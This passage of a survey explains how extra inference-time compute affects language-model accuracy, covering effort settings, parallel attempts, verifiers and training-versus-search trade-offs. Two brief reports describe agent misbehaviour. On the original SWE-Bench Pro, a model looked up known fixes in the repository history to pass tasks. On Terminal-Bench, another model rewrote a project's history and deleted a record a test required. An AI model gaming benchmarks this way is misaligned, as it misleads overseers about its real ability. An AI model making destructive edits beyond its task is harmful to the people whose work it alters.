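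Thinking sometimes made answers worse. Of the 204 problems that fewer than 60% of examinees missed, Qwen3-VL-32B answered 11 correctly without thinking but incorrectly with it. Those 11 are only 5% of the 204, but they are a large share of the problems the model could solve without thinking, which numbered only about 22 out of all 339.

### Overthinking and inverse scaling

Overthinking means that a model keeps working after it should have stopped, and inverse scaling means that accuracy falls as compute rises. Comparing the accuracy of short and long reasoning chains is not enough to demonstrate either, because models write the longest chains on hard problems, as the Korean exam shows, and they would get more of those wrong anyway.

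Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by making two open models, R1-32B and s1-32B, think for set budgets of 500 to 16,000 tokens on 60 AIME problems.

| Budget (tokens) | R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

Doubling R1-32B's thinking from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens raised its accuracy by 8.7 points. Doubling it again to 8,000 added 7.3 points, but going from 8,000 to 16,000 added only 1.1. Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy after 12,000 tokens to models abandoning correct answers.

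The reported fall in accuracy is doubtful because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The paper describes one fixed answer to each of 60 problems, so accuracy can change only in steps of 1.7 points, and a drop of 0.9 points is impossible. Between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, it counts 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right. The net loss would be 55 correct answers, but R1-32B had only about 33. Other studies also found that accuracy levels off, but these data can't establish that further thinking lowered it.

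*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy, using tasks designed to provoke this effect. In one task, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, along with up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and is asked how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. Models got nearly all of these questions right with little or no reasoning, but when the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to reason for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%. With irrelevant code instead of probabilities, it fell to about 80%.

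In a second version of the experiment, the models chose their own length. Gema and colleagues ranked five responses to each question from shortest to longest. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1 was right about 70% of the time in its shortest responses and 30% in its longest. A response may also be long because the model has already made a mistake, so this is weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes errors than the result for Opus 4, where the researchers set the budget.

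The errors seem to arise because models try to use everything in the prompt. In the reasoning traces, a model notices the irrelevant details, considers the simple answer, and then goes back to the details. OpenAI's o3 was more stable on the probability questions and improved with longer reasoning on those with code. Gema and colleagues also report declines on logic puzzles and on predicting students' grades, though a few worked examples largely corrected the grade predictions. They found no decline on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks. The study shows that longer thinking can make answers worse, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens in current use, because the tasks were built to expose this problem and the models date from 2025.

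### Gains and losses at higher effort settings

Most users control thinking through an effort setting. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models at several effort levels each. The table shows accuracy in per cent for two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and its smaller relative GPT-5.6 Luna. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

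| Model and test | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Luna, AIME 2026 | 25.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| Sol, AIME 2026 | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Sol, GPQA Diamond | 82.4 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| Luna, Terminal-Bench | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| Sol, Terminal-Bench | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Sol, SWE-Bench Pro, original | 65.9 | 61.4 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 77.3 |
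| Sol, SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | 43.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 | 61.4 | 59.1 |

On the AIME and GPQA Diamond, going from no reasoning to low effort brings most of the gain in accuracy. At low effort, Sol already scores so close to the maximum on the AIME that further thinking can add little, while Luna continues to improve.

The last two rows show how a benchmark can exaggerate the value of effort. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, the software's history sometimes contains the correct repair. Sol looked it up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol solved 59.1% of tasks at both levels. Some other models still gained from effort in the corrected version. Kimi K3 rose from 54.5% at low effort to 70.5% at its maximum, although the margins of error are wide with only 44 tasks.

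A higher average can also hide losses on individual problems. When Sol moved from high to extra high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before. All eight models failed some tasks at their highest effort level that they had solved at their lowest. In one case, GLM-5.2 at maximum effort rewrote a project's history and deleted a record that the external test required, while its run at lower effort passed. Higher effort led models to check their work more, but their checks did not always cover the external test's requirements.

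Chance could produce many of these losses, because each Terminal-Bench task ran only once per level. A model with an 80% chance of solving a task at either setting will succeed at the lower one and fail at the higher one 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2), and do the reverse just as often. Sun and colleagues ran each task four times on another software benchmark and found reversals at rates comparable to chance. A user therefore can't count on a higher setting to solve everything that a lower one did, but the data do not show that extra effort makes particular tasks harder for the model.

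The effect of reasoning effort also differs between models on the same questions. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about physical apparatus, moving from low to high effort raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered that of Google's Gemini from 15.5% to 8.0%. *CaveBench* suggests that more reasoning may lead a model to consider more details of an image without ensuring that it interprets them correctly.

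A better answer may come too late if there is a deadline. In the decision tasks of *Late but Valuable* (2026), a model chose the best final action in 668 of 1,200 cases with thinking and in 74 without. But when effort rose from low to high, the share of answers that arrived within ten seconds fell from 99.8% to 91.1%.

### What separates tasks that respond from tasks that do not

Whether longer thinking helps depends partly on whether the task has steps left to do. A model can count an apple and an orange immediately, so a longer chain only gives distractions more chances to interfere. But a competition problem may need many dependent steps, and a model that stops early won't finish them.

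McFadyen and colleagues suggest that a task also has to offer ways of using the extra compute, such as searching for other approaches, revising an answer or running a program to test it. FrontierMath and the hacking challenges offer these, and models improve strongly on both with more compute. The models had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam, and their gain there nearly doubled when they were told whether each answer was right. Tools are not sufficient for a large gain. Models had them on SWE-Bench Pro and improved little with a larger budget, though the usual budget there is already 16 million tokens.

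More thinking also can't supply information that is missing from both the prompt and the model. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) asked three models to rank 100 American stocks on 241 days in 2024, using either price data or news. A simulated fund bought the ten highest-ranked stocks, bet against the ten lowest and held each position for five trading days. Chen and Wang compared returns after trading costs at low reasoning effort with those at no or minimal reasoning.

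None of the nine comparisons showed a reliable gain. Six estimates were positive and three negative, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The intervals were wide, so a useful gain or a serious loss remains possible in most cases. The largest estimate was a gain of 0.06% a day, with an interval from -0.07% to 0.20%. When the researchers repeated the test three times on a smaller set of dates, using news that omitted company names, DeepSeek's model returned 0.09% a day less with low reasoning than with none. Its returns did not rise steadily from low to maximum effort.

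The test involved very little thinking for one of the three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, which wrote only about 90 reasoning tokens per 25-stock request at low effort. DeepSeek's model averaged about 22,000 across its reasoning levels, so its lack of improvement is more informative. Stock prices are an extreme case of missing knowledge because they depend on future events. Missing knowledge may also limit HealthBench results, though McFadyen and colleagues say their set-up or the automated grading may have held the scores down.

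These differences depend on the model as well as the task. Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early on FrontierMath, but most of their successors kept improving with larger budgets on the same problems, so a plateau in one model is a poor guide to where the next will level off.

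## One long chain or many parallel attempts

A user can use inference-time compute to let the model follow one line of work for longer, which researchers call serial scaling, or to run several attempts at once, which they call parallel scaling. Suppose a user buys a million tokens at $20 per million from a model that writes 100 tokens a second. A single chain of a million tokens takes about 2 hours and 47 minutes. Ten chains of 100,000 tokens each, running side by side, also cost $20 in total but take about 17 minutes.

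Serial speed therefore limits the length of a chain (depth) but not the number of parallel attempts (width). A user who needs an answer within 17 minutes can't give this model a chain of more than 100,000 tokens without a faster chip, but can pay more to run ten or a hundred attempts at once. Running more attempts is like adding workers to a job, so width is closer to Bostrom's collective superintelligence than to his speed superintelligence.

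### How much time extra attempts take

Running a few extra attempts in parallel takes almost no extra time, because each time the hardware loads the model's weights, it can use them for every attempt. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this with s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 500 competition problems. Going from one attempt to 16 raised accuracy by nearly 10% with almost no added delay. A single longer chain reached the same accuracy with a ninth of the tokens but took 1.6 times as long.

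Memory limits how many attempts can run at once. Each chain stores intermediate data on the chip, and when the memory is full, some chains have to wait. In *Hidden States as Early Signals*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a small model on the 2025 AIME, running 64 attempts per problem on one chip. The average time per problem rose from 145 seconds to 1,430, and chains spent about 40% of their time waiting. Taking the most common answer raised accuracy from 81.3% to 86.7%, but used 64 times as many tokens. An operator could avoid most of the waiting by spreading the attempts across more chips, though the user would still have to wait for the slowest chain.

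### The chance of at least one success

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a probability p = 0.1 of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, for ten attempts and 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%, for 50. If the model lacks an idea that the problem requires, p may be so close to zero that even thousands of attempts are unlikely to solve it.

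The formula applies to one problem at a time. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that using a benchmark's average success rate in the formula overstates the benefit of more attempts when the problems differ in difficulty. The table compares two benchmarks on which a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time on average.

| Attempts | p = 0.1 for every problem | p = 0.19 for half, 0.01 for the rest |
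|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 49% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 70% |

Results on real benchmarks resemble the right-hand column. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a ByteDance model on 456 problems from leading programming competitions. One attempt solved about 38% of them. With p = 0.38, the formula predicts that 256 attempts would solve practically all the problems, but they solved only about 73%.

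### Choosing among the answers

With p = 0.1 and 50 attempts, a user almost certainly has at least one correct answer, but on average 45 of the 50 are wrong. A user who picks one at random is right 10% of the time, the same as with a single attempt. The other 49 attempts help only if a person or a program can recognise a correct answer. In formal mathematics a proof checker can do this, and in programming a good set of tests often can.

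Majority voting needs no checker, because the software simply returns the most common final answer. This works even if most attempts are wrong, provided that the wrong answers are scattered. If 30% of attempts give the right answer and no wrong answer gets more than 20%, the right one becomes more likely to win as the number of attempts grows. But if 40% of attempts give the same wrong answer, more attempts make that answer more likely to win. Voting also needs answers that software can compare. As Zhang and colleagues point out, it suits mathematical problems with numerical answers, but two correct programs may look quite different.

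A model can instead read all the attempts and then decide. *HeavySkill* (2026) tested this on 10,000 questions with 16 attempts each. When more than half of the attempts were right, the model that read them was right over 98% of the time. It could also often find the correct answer when most attempts had missed it, which is hard to do by voting. This method adds some sequential work to the parallel attempts, because the model reads them only after they are finished.

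Best-of-n selection scores each of n attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. The score can come from tests or from a learned verifier, a model trained to judge whether an answer is correct. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and each attempt has a 10% chance of being right. Among 50 attempts, about 5 will be right and 45 wrong, and the verifier will accept about 4.5 of each. An answer picked at random from those accepted is therefore right about half the time. Making 500 attempts doesn't change this, because the verifier accepts ten times as many right answers and ten times as many wrong ones.

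Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit when their model judged its own programs. At least one of eight attempts was correct on about 54% of problems. The model's choice was correct on 43% when it judged each program once and on 48% when it judged each one eight times. They conclude that the main obstacle is the verifier's ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones, not the number of times it judges them.

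### How the best mix depends on difficulty

Snell, Lee and colleagues published the best-known early comparison of depth and width, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), a month before OpenAI released o1. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition problems, sorted into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. To test width, they had the model make independent attempts, and to test depth, they specially trained it to revise its answer repeatedly. In both cases a verifier chose the final answer.

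On the easier problems, spending the whole budget on revisions worked best, because the first attempt was often nearly right. Harder problems needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts, which could try a different approach. On the hardest problems, neither method made much progress. By choosing the mix according to difficulty, Snell and colleagues matched best-of-n selection with as little as a quarter of the compute. They did not count the compute used to estimate difficulty, which was far larger than the budgets they were comparing.

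The study also found weaknesses in both methods. When the model revised a correct answer, it made the answer wrong about 38% of the time, so the software had to choose among all the versions instead of taking the last. Snell and colleagues also tried using a verifier to guide the search step by step. On easy problems, accuracy fell as the search grew, because the search found solutions that the verifier overrated. Some of these solutions ended in repetitive filler, and others were only one or two steps long.

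Recent studies disagree about whether depth or width is better on average. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote a program, looked for errors in it and revised it, for up to 16 rounds. With 160,000 tokens per problem, this method solved about 49% of the problems, compared with 45% for parallel attempts. Its score levelled off at about 55% after 500,000 tokens. Running 16 such chains side by side raised the score to 61%, using 15 times as many tokens (7.6 million per problem) but, with enough hardware, little extra time. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) also favours depth, as a small model did significantly better on olympiad questions with 256,000 tokens in sequence than with a vote over 16 attempts of 16,000 tokens each.

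*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with models from 2025 or earlier. With up to eight attempts, independent attempts beat sequential ones in both mathematics and programming. But the paper compared equal numbers of answers, not equal numbers of tokens. A model given its earlier answers generated much less reasoning before the next one, and sometimes repeated the same program word for word.

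Gu and colleagues ruled out two other explanations. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt did not lower accuracy, so the longer text was not the main problem. The gap also remained when they used a perfect checker to pick the best answer from each sequence. Depth is therefore likely to help when the model gets useful criticism and keeps working, as Zhang and colleagues trained theirs to do, but much less when the model is simply told to answer again.

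### Splitting a fixed budget between runs

The UK AI Security Institute's study, described in the previous section, also compared depth and width on newer models. McFadyen and colleagues used a fixed token budget for one run or split it among two, five or ten independent runs, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. On FrontierMath, for example, they compared one run of 10 million tokens with ten runs of 1 million each. The table gives averages over six models at the largest budget for each benchmark.

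| Benchmark | Persistent environment | One run | Ten runs | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HealthBench | No | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | No | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| Terminal-Bench | Yes | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | Yes | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Yes | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |

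Parallel runs helped most on the two benchmarks without a persistent environment, which is a computer where the model's files and changes remain from one step to the next. On those two benchmarks, a model can give a complete answer in a few thousand tokens. In a persistent environment, each new run has to repeat early work, such as exploring the software, and a tenth of the budget may not be enough to do that and then get further than the previous run.

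On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget into parallel runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, though this result is uncertain because the test had only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that newer models get more out of a single long run.

The large gains in the first two rows probably overstate what a user would get, because a user without an answer key still has to find the successful run. The two approaches also had the same budget but did not necessarily use the same amount of it. Most single runs on these two benchmarks stopped early, while ten runs could use more.

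Another problem with HealthBench is its automated grader. Compared with two stronger graders, it overrated 17% of answers by more than 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1, and underrated about as many. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out. That is true of an average, but not of a measure that needs only one success in ten runs, because each run is another chance for an answer to be overrated. On Humanity's Last Exam, the grader almost never accepted a wrong answer.

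### Problems that width cannot speed up

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that for many important problems, no amount of extra parallel computation is enough, and progress requires more steps in sequence. It uses Sudoku as an example. Several people could fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at the same time, but in a hard puzzle each square depends on the others, so extra people would have to wait.

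Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if it belongs to the class TC and inherently serial if it does not. TC contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with a depth that grows no faster than a fixed power of log n. For an input of 1,000 symbols, the square of log n is only about 100, so the depth can stay far below the length of the input. Rearranging five objects is a parallel problem, because a machine can merge the instructions in about log n levels. Computing the output of an arbitrary circuit is inherently serial, because each gate needs the results of earlier ones. This last classification assumes that TC is smaller than P, which is unproven, like the conjecture behind the earlier results about TC0.

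Enough parallel attempts could in principle replace one long chain, but the number needed is impractical. A machine could guess all the intermediate results at once and check in parallel whether they fit together. If a problem has 30 intermediate results, each either yes or no, a random guess at all of them is right about once in a billion attempts. Each additional result doubles the number of attempts needed.

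Liu and colleagues classify physical simulation, planning and mathematical question answering as inherently serial problems. The case for simulation is strong, because colliding billiard balls can imitate any computer. For mathematics they rely on an analogy between solving a school problem and evaluating a circuit of arithmetic operations. They also cite Aggarwal and Welleck's finding that longer chains beat majority voting at the same token budget on four mathematics benchmarks. That result could be due to the weakness of voting as much as to a need for serial reasoning.

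The definition also concerns the worst case. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that most instances that arise in practice may have a parallel solution, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. They add that for problems harder than P, the main obstacle is the amount of computation, not its order. Sudoku on larger grids is probably such a problem, which makes it an awkward example of the need for sequential steps. If finding a proof mostly means searching through many ideas that are easy to check, parallel attempts can help a great deal.

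Many tasks lie between these extremes, with some parts that can run side by side and others that can't. Amdahl's law gives the greatest possible gain from dividing such a task among N workers, where s is the share of the work that has to run in sequence:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

If s, the sequential share of the work, is 0.2, four workers finish 2.5 times as fast as one, and adding more workers can't raise the speedup above five times. A faster chip speeds up the sequential part as well. *Parason* (2026) lists several systems, including Multiverse and ThreadWeaver, in which a model splits its reasoning into parallel branches and merges the results. These systems reduce the wait by shortening the longest path of tokens, but the steps on that path still have to run in order.

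### Deep Think, Pro and subagents

AI companies sell modes that combine long chains with parallel attempts. Google released Deep Think with Gemini 2.5 in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues cite it as an example of systems that coordinate multiple attempts, verification and search. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes the Pro version as using parallel test-time compute, but does not give the number of attempts or explain how the system turns them into one answer.

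GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultra setting runs four subagents in parallel, mainly to save time. Raschka expected it to score about as well as Max, but no benchmark results for Ultra were available when he wrote in July 2026. Four subagents could finish the work up to four times as fast as one if it divided perfectly, or up to 2.5 times as fast if a fifth of it had to run in sequence.

To compare a parallel mode with a single long chain, a buyer would need to know how many attempts it makes, how many tokens each one uses and how the system chooses or merges the results. Without those details, the buyer can't tell whether a higher score came from deeper reasoning in each attempt, more attempts or a better verifier.

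## Longer thinking and better training as substitutes

Up to a point, a developer can make up for less training by letting the model think longer, or the other way round. The developer pays for training once, but longer thinking adds to the cost of every question. Researchers first measured this trade-off in board games, where they could train hundreds of small game-playing models from scratch and have them play one another.

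### Hex and chess

In the game of Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect their own two sides. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play it, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. He used AlphaZero, a method from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind in which a program learns by playing against itself. At each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations and uses the network to estimate which are promising. A larger tree means more thinking time, and Jones could vary its size from one position to 512 without retraining the network.

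Jones measured strength in Elo points, the rating scale of tournament chess. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

so a lead of 100 points means a score of about 64%. Over the range where training helped, ten times as much training compute added about 500 points. A player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the games. A larger search also made a given network stronger, though the gain eventually levelled off.

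On the 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much search compute, and ten times as much search was worth about seven times as much training. This trade-off ended once the search was down to a single position, because there was nothing left to cut. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength. He suggests that the two trade off this way because a search has to find a good move only in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position that might arise.

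Whether more training or more search takes less compute depends on how many games the program will play. Let T be the compute used for training and S the compute used for all the searching the program will ever do. Ten times as much training changes the total from T + S to 10T + S/15, which is less once S exceeds about 9.6T. A program that will play millions of games should therefore train more, while search is the better use of compute if it will play only a few.

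For chess, a hobbyist's page, rebel13.nl's *time odds matches*, gives the Elo gain from each doubling of thinking time for two strong programs.

| Thinking time | Stockfish 14 | Komodo Dragon 2.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 to 2 seconds | +37 | +55 |
| 2 to 4 seconds | +35 | +47 |
| 4 to 8 seconds | +15 | +44 |
| 8 to 16 seconds | +27 | +34 |

Neither program's strength follows a straight line on a logarithmic time axis. Komodo's gains shrink with each increase in time, while Stockfish's are uneven but end lower than they began. Each program played only against itself, so the figures may not apply to games against other opponents.

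Better judgement can also make up for a much smaller search. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The difference in computation was smaller than the difference in positions examined, because AlphaZero's network did far more computation on each position.

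### Exchange rates for language models

The measurements for language models are rougher. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, compares models by training compute. To score 70% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, models in one range of training compute needed about 111,000 tokens. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. This ratio is close to Jones's figure for Hex, but it measures tokens rather than compute. A model with less training compute is usually smaller, so each of its tokens takes less computation, and the ratio in compute is probably below 14.

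Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier survey of techniques, *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), estimated that using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute could save about nine-tenths of the training compute. According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, ten times as much inference compute is often worth 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute. That range comes from work by Jones and by Villalobos and Atkinson, so it is not independent support.

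Those figures mostly concern the initial training on large amounts of text. For reinforcement learning, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a much worse rate from two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1. A hundred times as much inference compute raised accuracy on the AIME from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At roughly half the slope, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times the compute to match the gain from inference. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes the estimate. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, and the slopes were estimated from a few points. A better algorithm can also change the slope. In another, much smaller study, one method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from the same increase in compute. The 10,000 figure is therefore an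 estimate for one company's early method, and it is weak evidence of how much compute reinforcement learning needs now.

### How planned thinking changes training

A developer who knows that users will make many attempts at each problem should also train a different model. The usual rule, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is to train on about 20 tokens of text for each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model). This gives the best single answers for a given training budget, but it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards.

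Roberts and colleagues count the computation for both training and use. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, training takes about 6ND operations, and k attempts take about 2Nk operations for each token of the answer. A smaller model can therefore make more attempts on the same budget. The table compares two models on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Both models have the same training budget and the same budget for use. The success rates are measured, and the token counts and numbers of attempts are calculated from the two formulas.

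| | Usual rule | Smaller model, trained longer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Parameters | 455 million | 37 million |
| Training tokens | 9 billion | 115 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 21 | 3,100 |
| Attempts | 2 | 27 |
| At least one attempt correct | 27.3% | 49.9% |

The smaller model, trained for longer, did better on all eight tasks in the study, and it kept its advantage after fine-tuning on the three tasks where Roberts and colleagues tested this. But all the models had fewer than a billion parameters, the tasks were simple, and a user would need some way to recognise the correct attempt. Developers already depart from the rule to make each query cheaper. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, or about 290 per parameter.

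### Better training taken as speed

Better training also reduces the amount of thinking a model needs to reach a given result. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, compared two OpenAI models on FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached the same score with about 5 million.

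At the same serial speed, the newer model would write its answers in less than an eighth of the time. The cost fell less, by a factor of about three, because each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive. A user who preferred accuracy could have used the saved tokens for a higher effort level instead, so the same improvement in training could make answers either faster or better.

Epoch AI gives several reasons why models need less computation for the same result. Developers train them to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, and smaller models catch up with older, larger ones. Two models eight months apart differ in too many ways for us to tell how much each change contributed. The UK AI Security Institute found no clear gain in efficiency on its small FrontierMath sample.

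### Making the gain permanent

The benefit of long thinking normally ends with the answer. If a model uses a million tokens on a problem today, it has to use them again when another user asks tomorrow. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these temporary gains from what it calls training-time amortization, in which developers later build the gains into the model. A developer lets the model work at length on many problems, then trains it on the correct solutions. The improved model can then attempt harder problems, and its solutions become training material for the next round.

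AlphaZero is the clearest case. Its network begins with random play. At each turn, the search finds a better move than the network would choose alone, and training adjusts the network towards that move and towards predicting the winner. The next search starts from this improved network. Jones's program searched 64 positions per move during training and went from random to perfect play on the 9 × 9 board in a little under three hours on one graphics card, without any human games. By his exchange rate, a program would need about 34 times as much training compute to play equally well without a 64-position search. The rules of the game determine the winner, so training always has a reliable measure of success.

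DeepSeek used one round of a similar process to make R1. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how a partly trained version of the model generated many candidate solutions and how DeepSeek kept the best for the 800,000-sample set it used to fine-tune R1. DeepSeek then trained six smaller models on the same set. These have between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion. Training a smaller model to imitate a stronger one is called distillation.

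DeepSeek also tried its large-scale reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the distilled models did better. The small models could learn from solutions they would rarely or never have found themselves. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the distilled models with 32 and 70 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on programming and mathematics tasks.

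But the models distilled from R1 learned to solve problems by writing long chains of reasoning. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five of these models on four simple tasks, including adding a list of numbers. The chance of a correct sum fell exponentially with the length of the list, but more slowly for larger models. The characteristic length of this decline, which is greater when accuracy falls more slowly, was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. Larger models in this family could solve larger problems, but they did not use systematically fewer tokens to solve the same ones.

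Finding good solutions seems to take much more computation than learning from them. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved every response a small model wrote during 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate these responses, both correct and incorrect, in their original order and without rewards. On four benchmarks, the copy's success rates stayed within an average of 0.2 to 1.1 points of the original run's.

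A copy of the same model nearly matched the fully trained one after training repeatedly on only the responses from the last training step, which made up 0.1% of the total. On a set of logic puzzles, the copy scored 0.9 points below the fully trained model, while the untrained model scored 71.9 points below it. A smaller model needed the responses from the last 50 steps to recover most of its gain on school mathematics.

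Such gains last only if later training preserves them. When Sheng and colleagues trained the copy on the responses in reverse order, its accuracy on one mathematics benchmark rose from about 57% to 70% within 100 updates, then fell back to 57% as it reached the early, weaker responses.

### What reinforcement learning adds

A model can learn from its own solutions only if it finds some. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning with checkable answers mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve before this training. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

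Training can make a model more reliable overall while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose the base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving any problem, while the trained model has a 60% chance on four-fifths of the problems and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 48% |
| 10 | 40% | 80% |
| 100 | 99% | 80% |

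Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than base models with one attempt at problems in mathematics, programming and questions about images, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

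Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 such problems in a school mathematics test, the base model had produced sound reasoning at least once. A model distilled from R1, by contrast, beat its base model at every number of attempts. In a small experiment with a newer model, Qwen3-14B, *What Broke & Why* (2026) again found the base model ahead when given many attempts. Training raised single-attempt accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts.

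Other researchers have found gains in reach, though often with outside help. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over five starting models. In each of three rounds, they selected ten problems that the model first solved after a little more than 32 attempts and ten that it narrowly failed to solve within 256. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to these 20 problems, then applied reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, which supports Yue and colleagues' conclusion about that method.

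*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports a gain without such a teacher. Applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly trained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32, whereas fine-tuning on worked examples before reinforcement learning only made the model more reliable. Thirty-two attempts is a low limit for this test, since some of Yue and colleagues' curves crossed only at hundreds of attempts.

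A model might also learn to combine skills it already has. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions, such as f and g, but not the combination f(g(x)). The models then learned to combine the functions through reinforcement learning, and the skill carried over to new settings. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. Models that had seen worked examples of two-part problems improved on problems with three to five parts, but models that had only the separate skills did not improve.

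In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40.3% to 69.4%. This accuracy is an average over attempts, so the gain could come from greater reliability alone.

Qu attributes the disagreement to differences in what models can do before reinforcement learning. If a model sometimes produces a whole solution, reinforcement learning makes that solution more common. If it has the separate skills but almost never combines them, training may fail because there are no successes to reward, as happened in Qu's tests on three small models. A modest number of worked examples combining the skills was enough to get learning started. If the skills are missing, the model needs other training first. This explanation fits most of the conflicting results, although the evidence comes from small models and artificial tasks.

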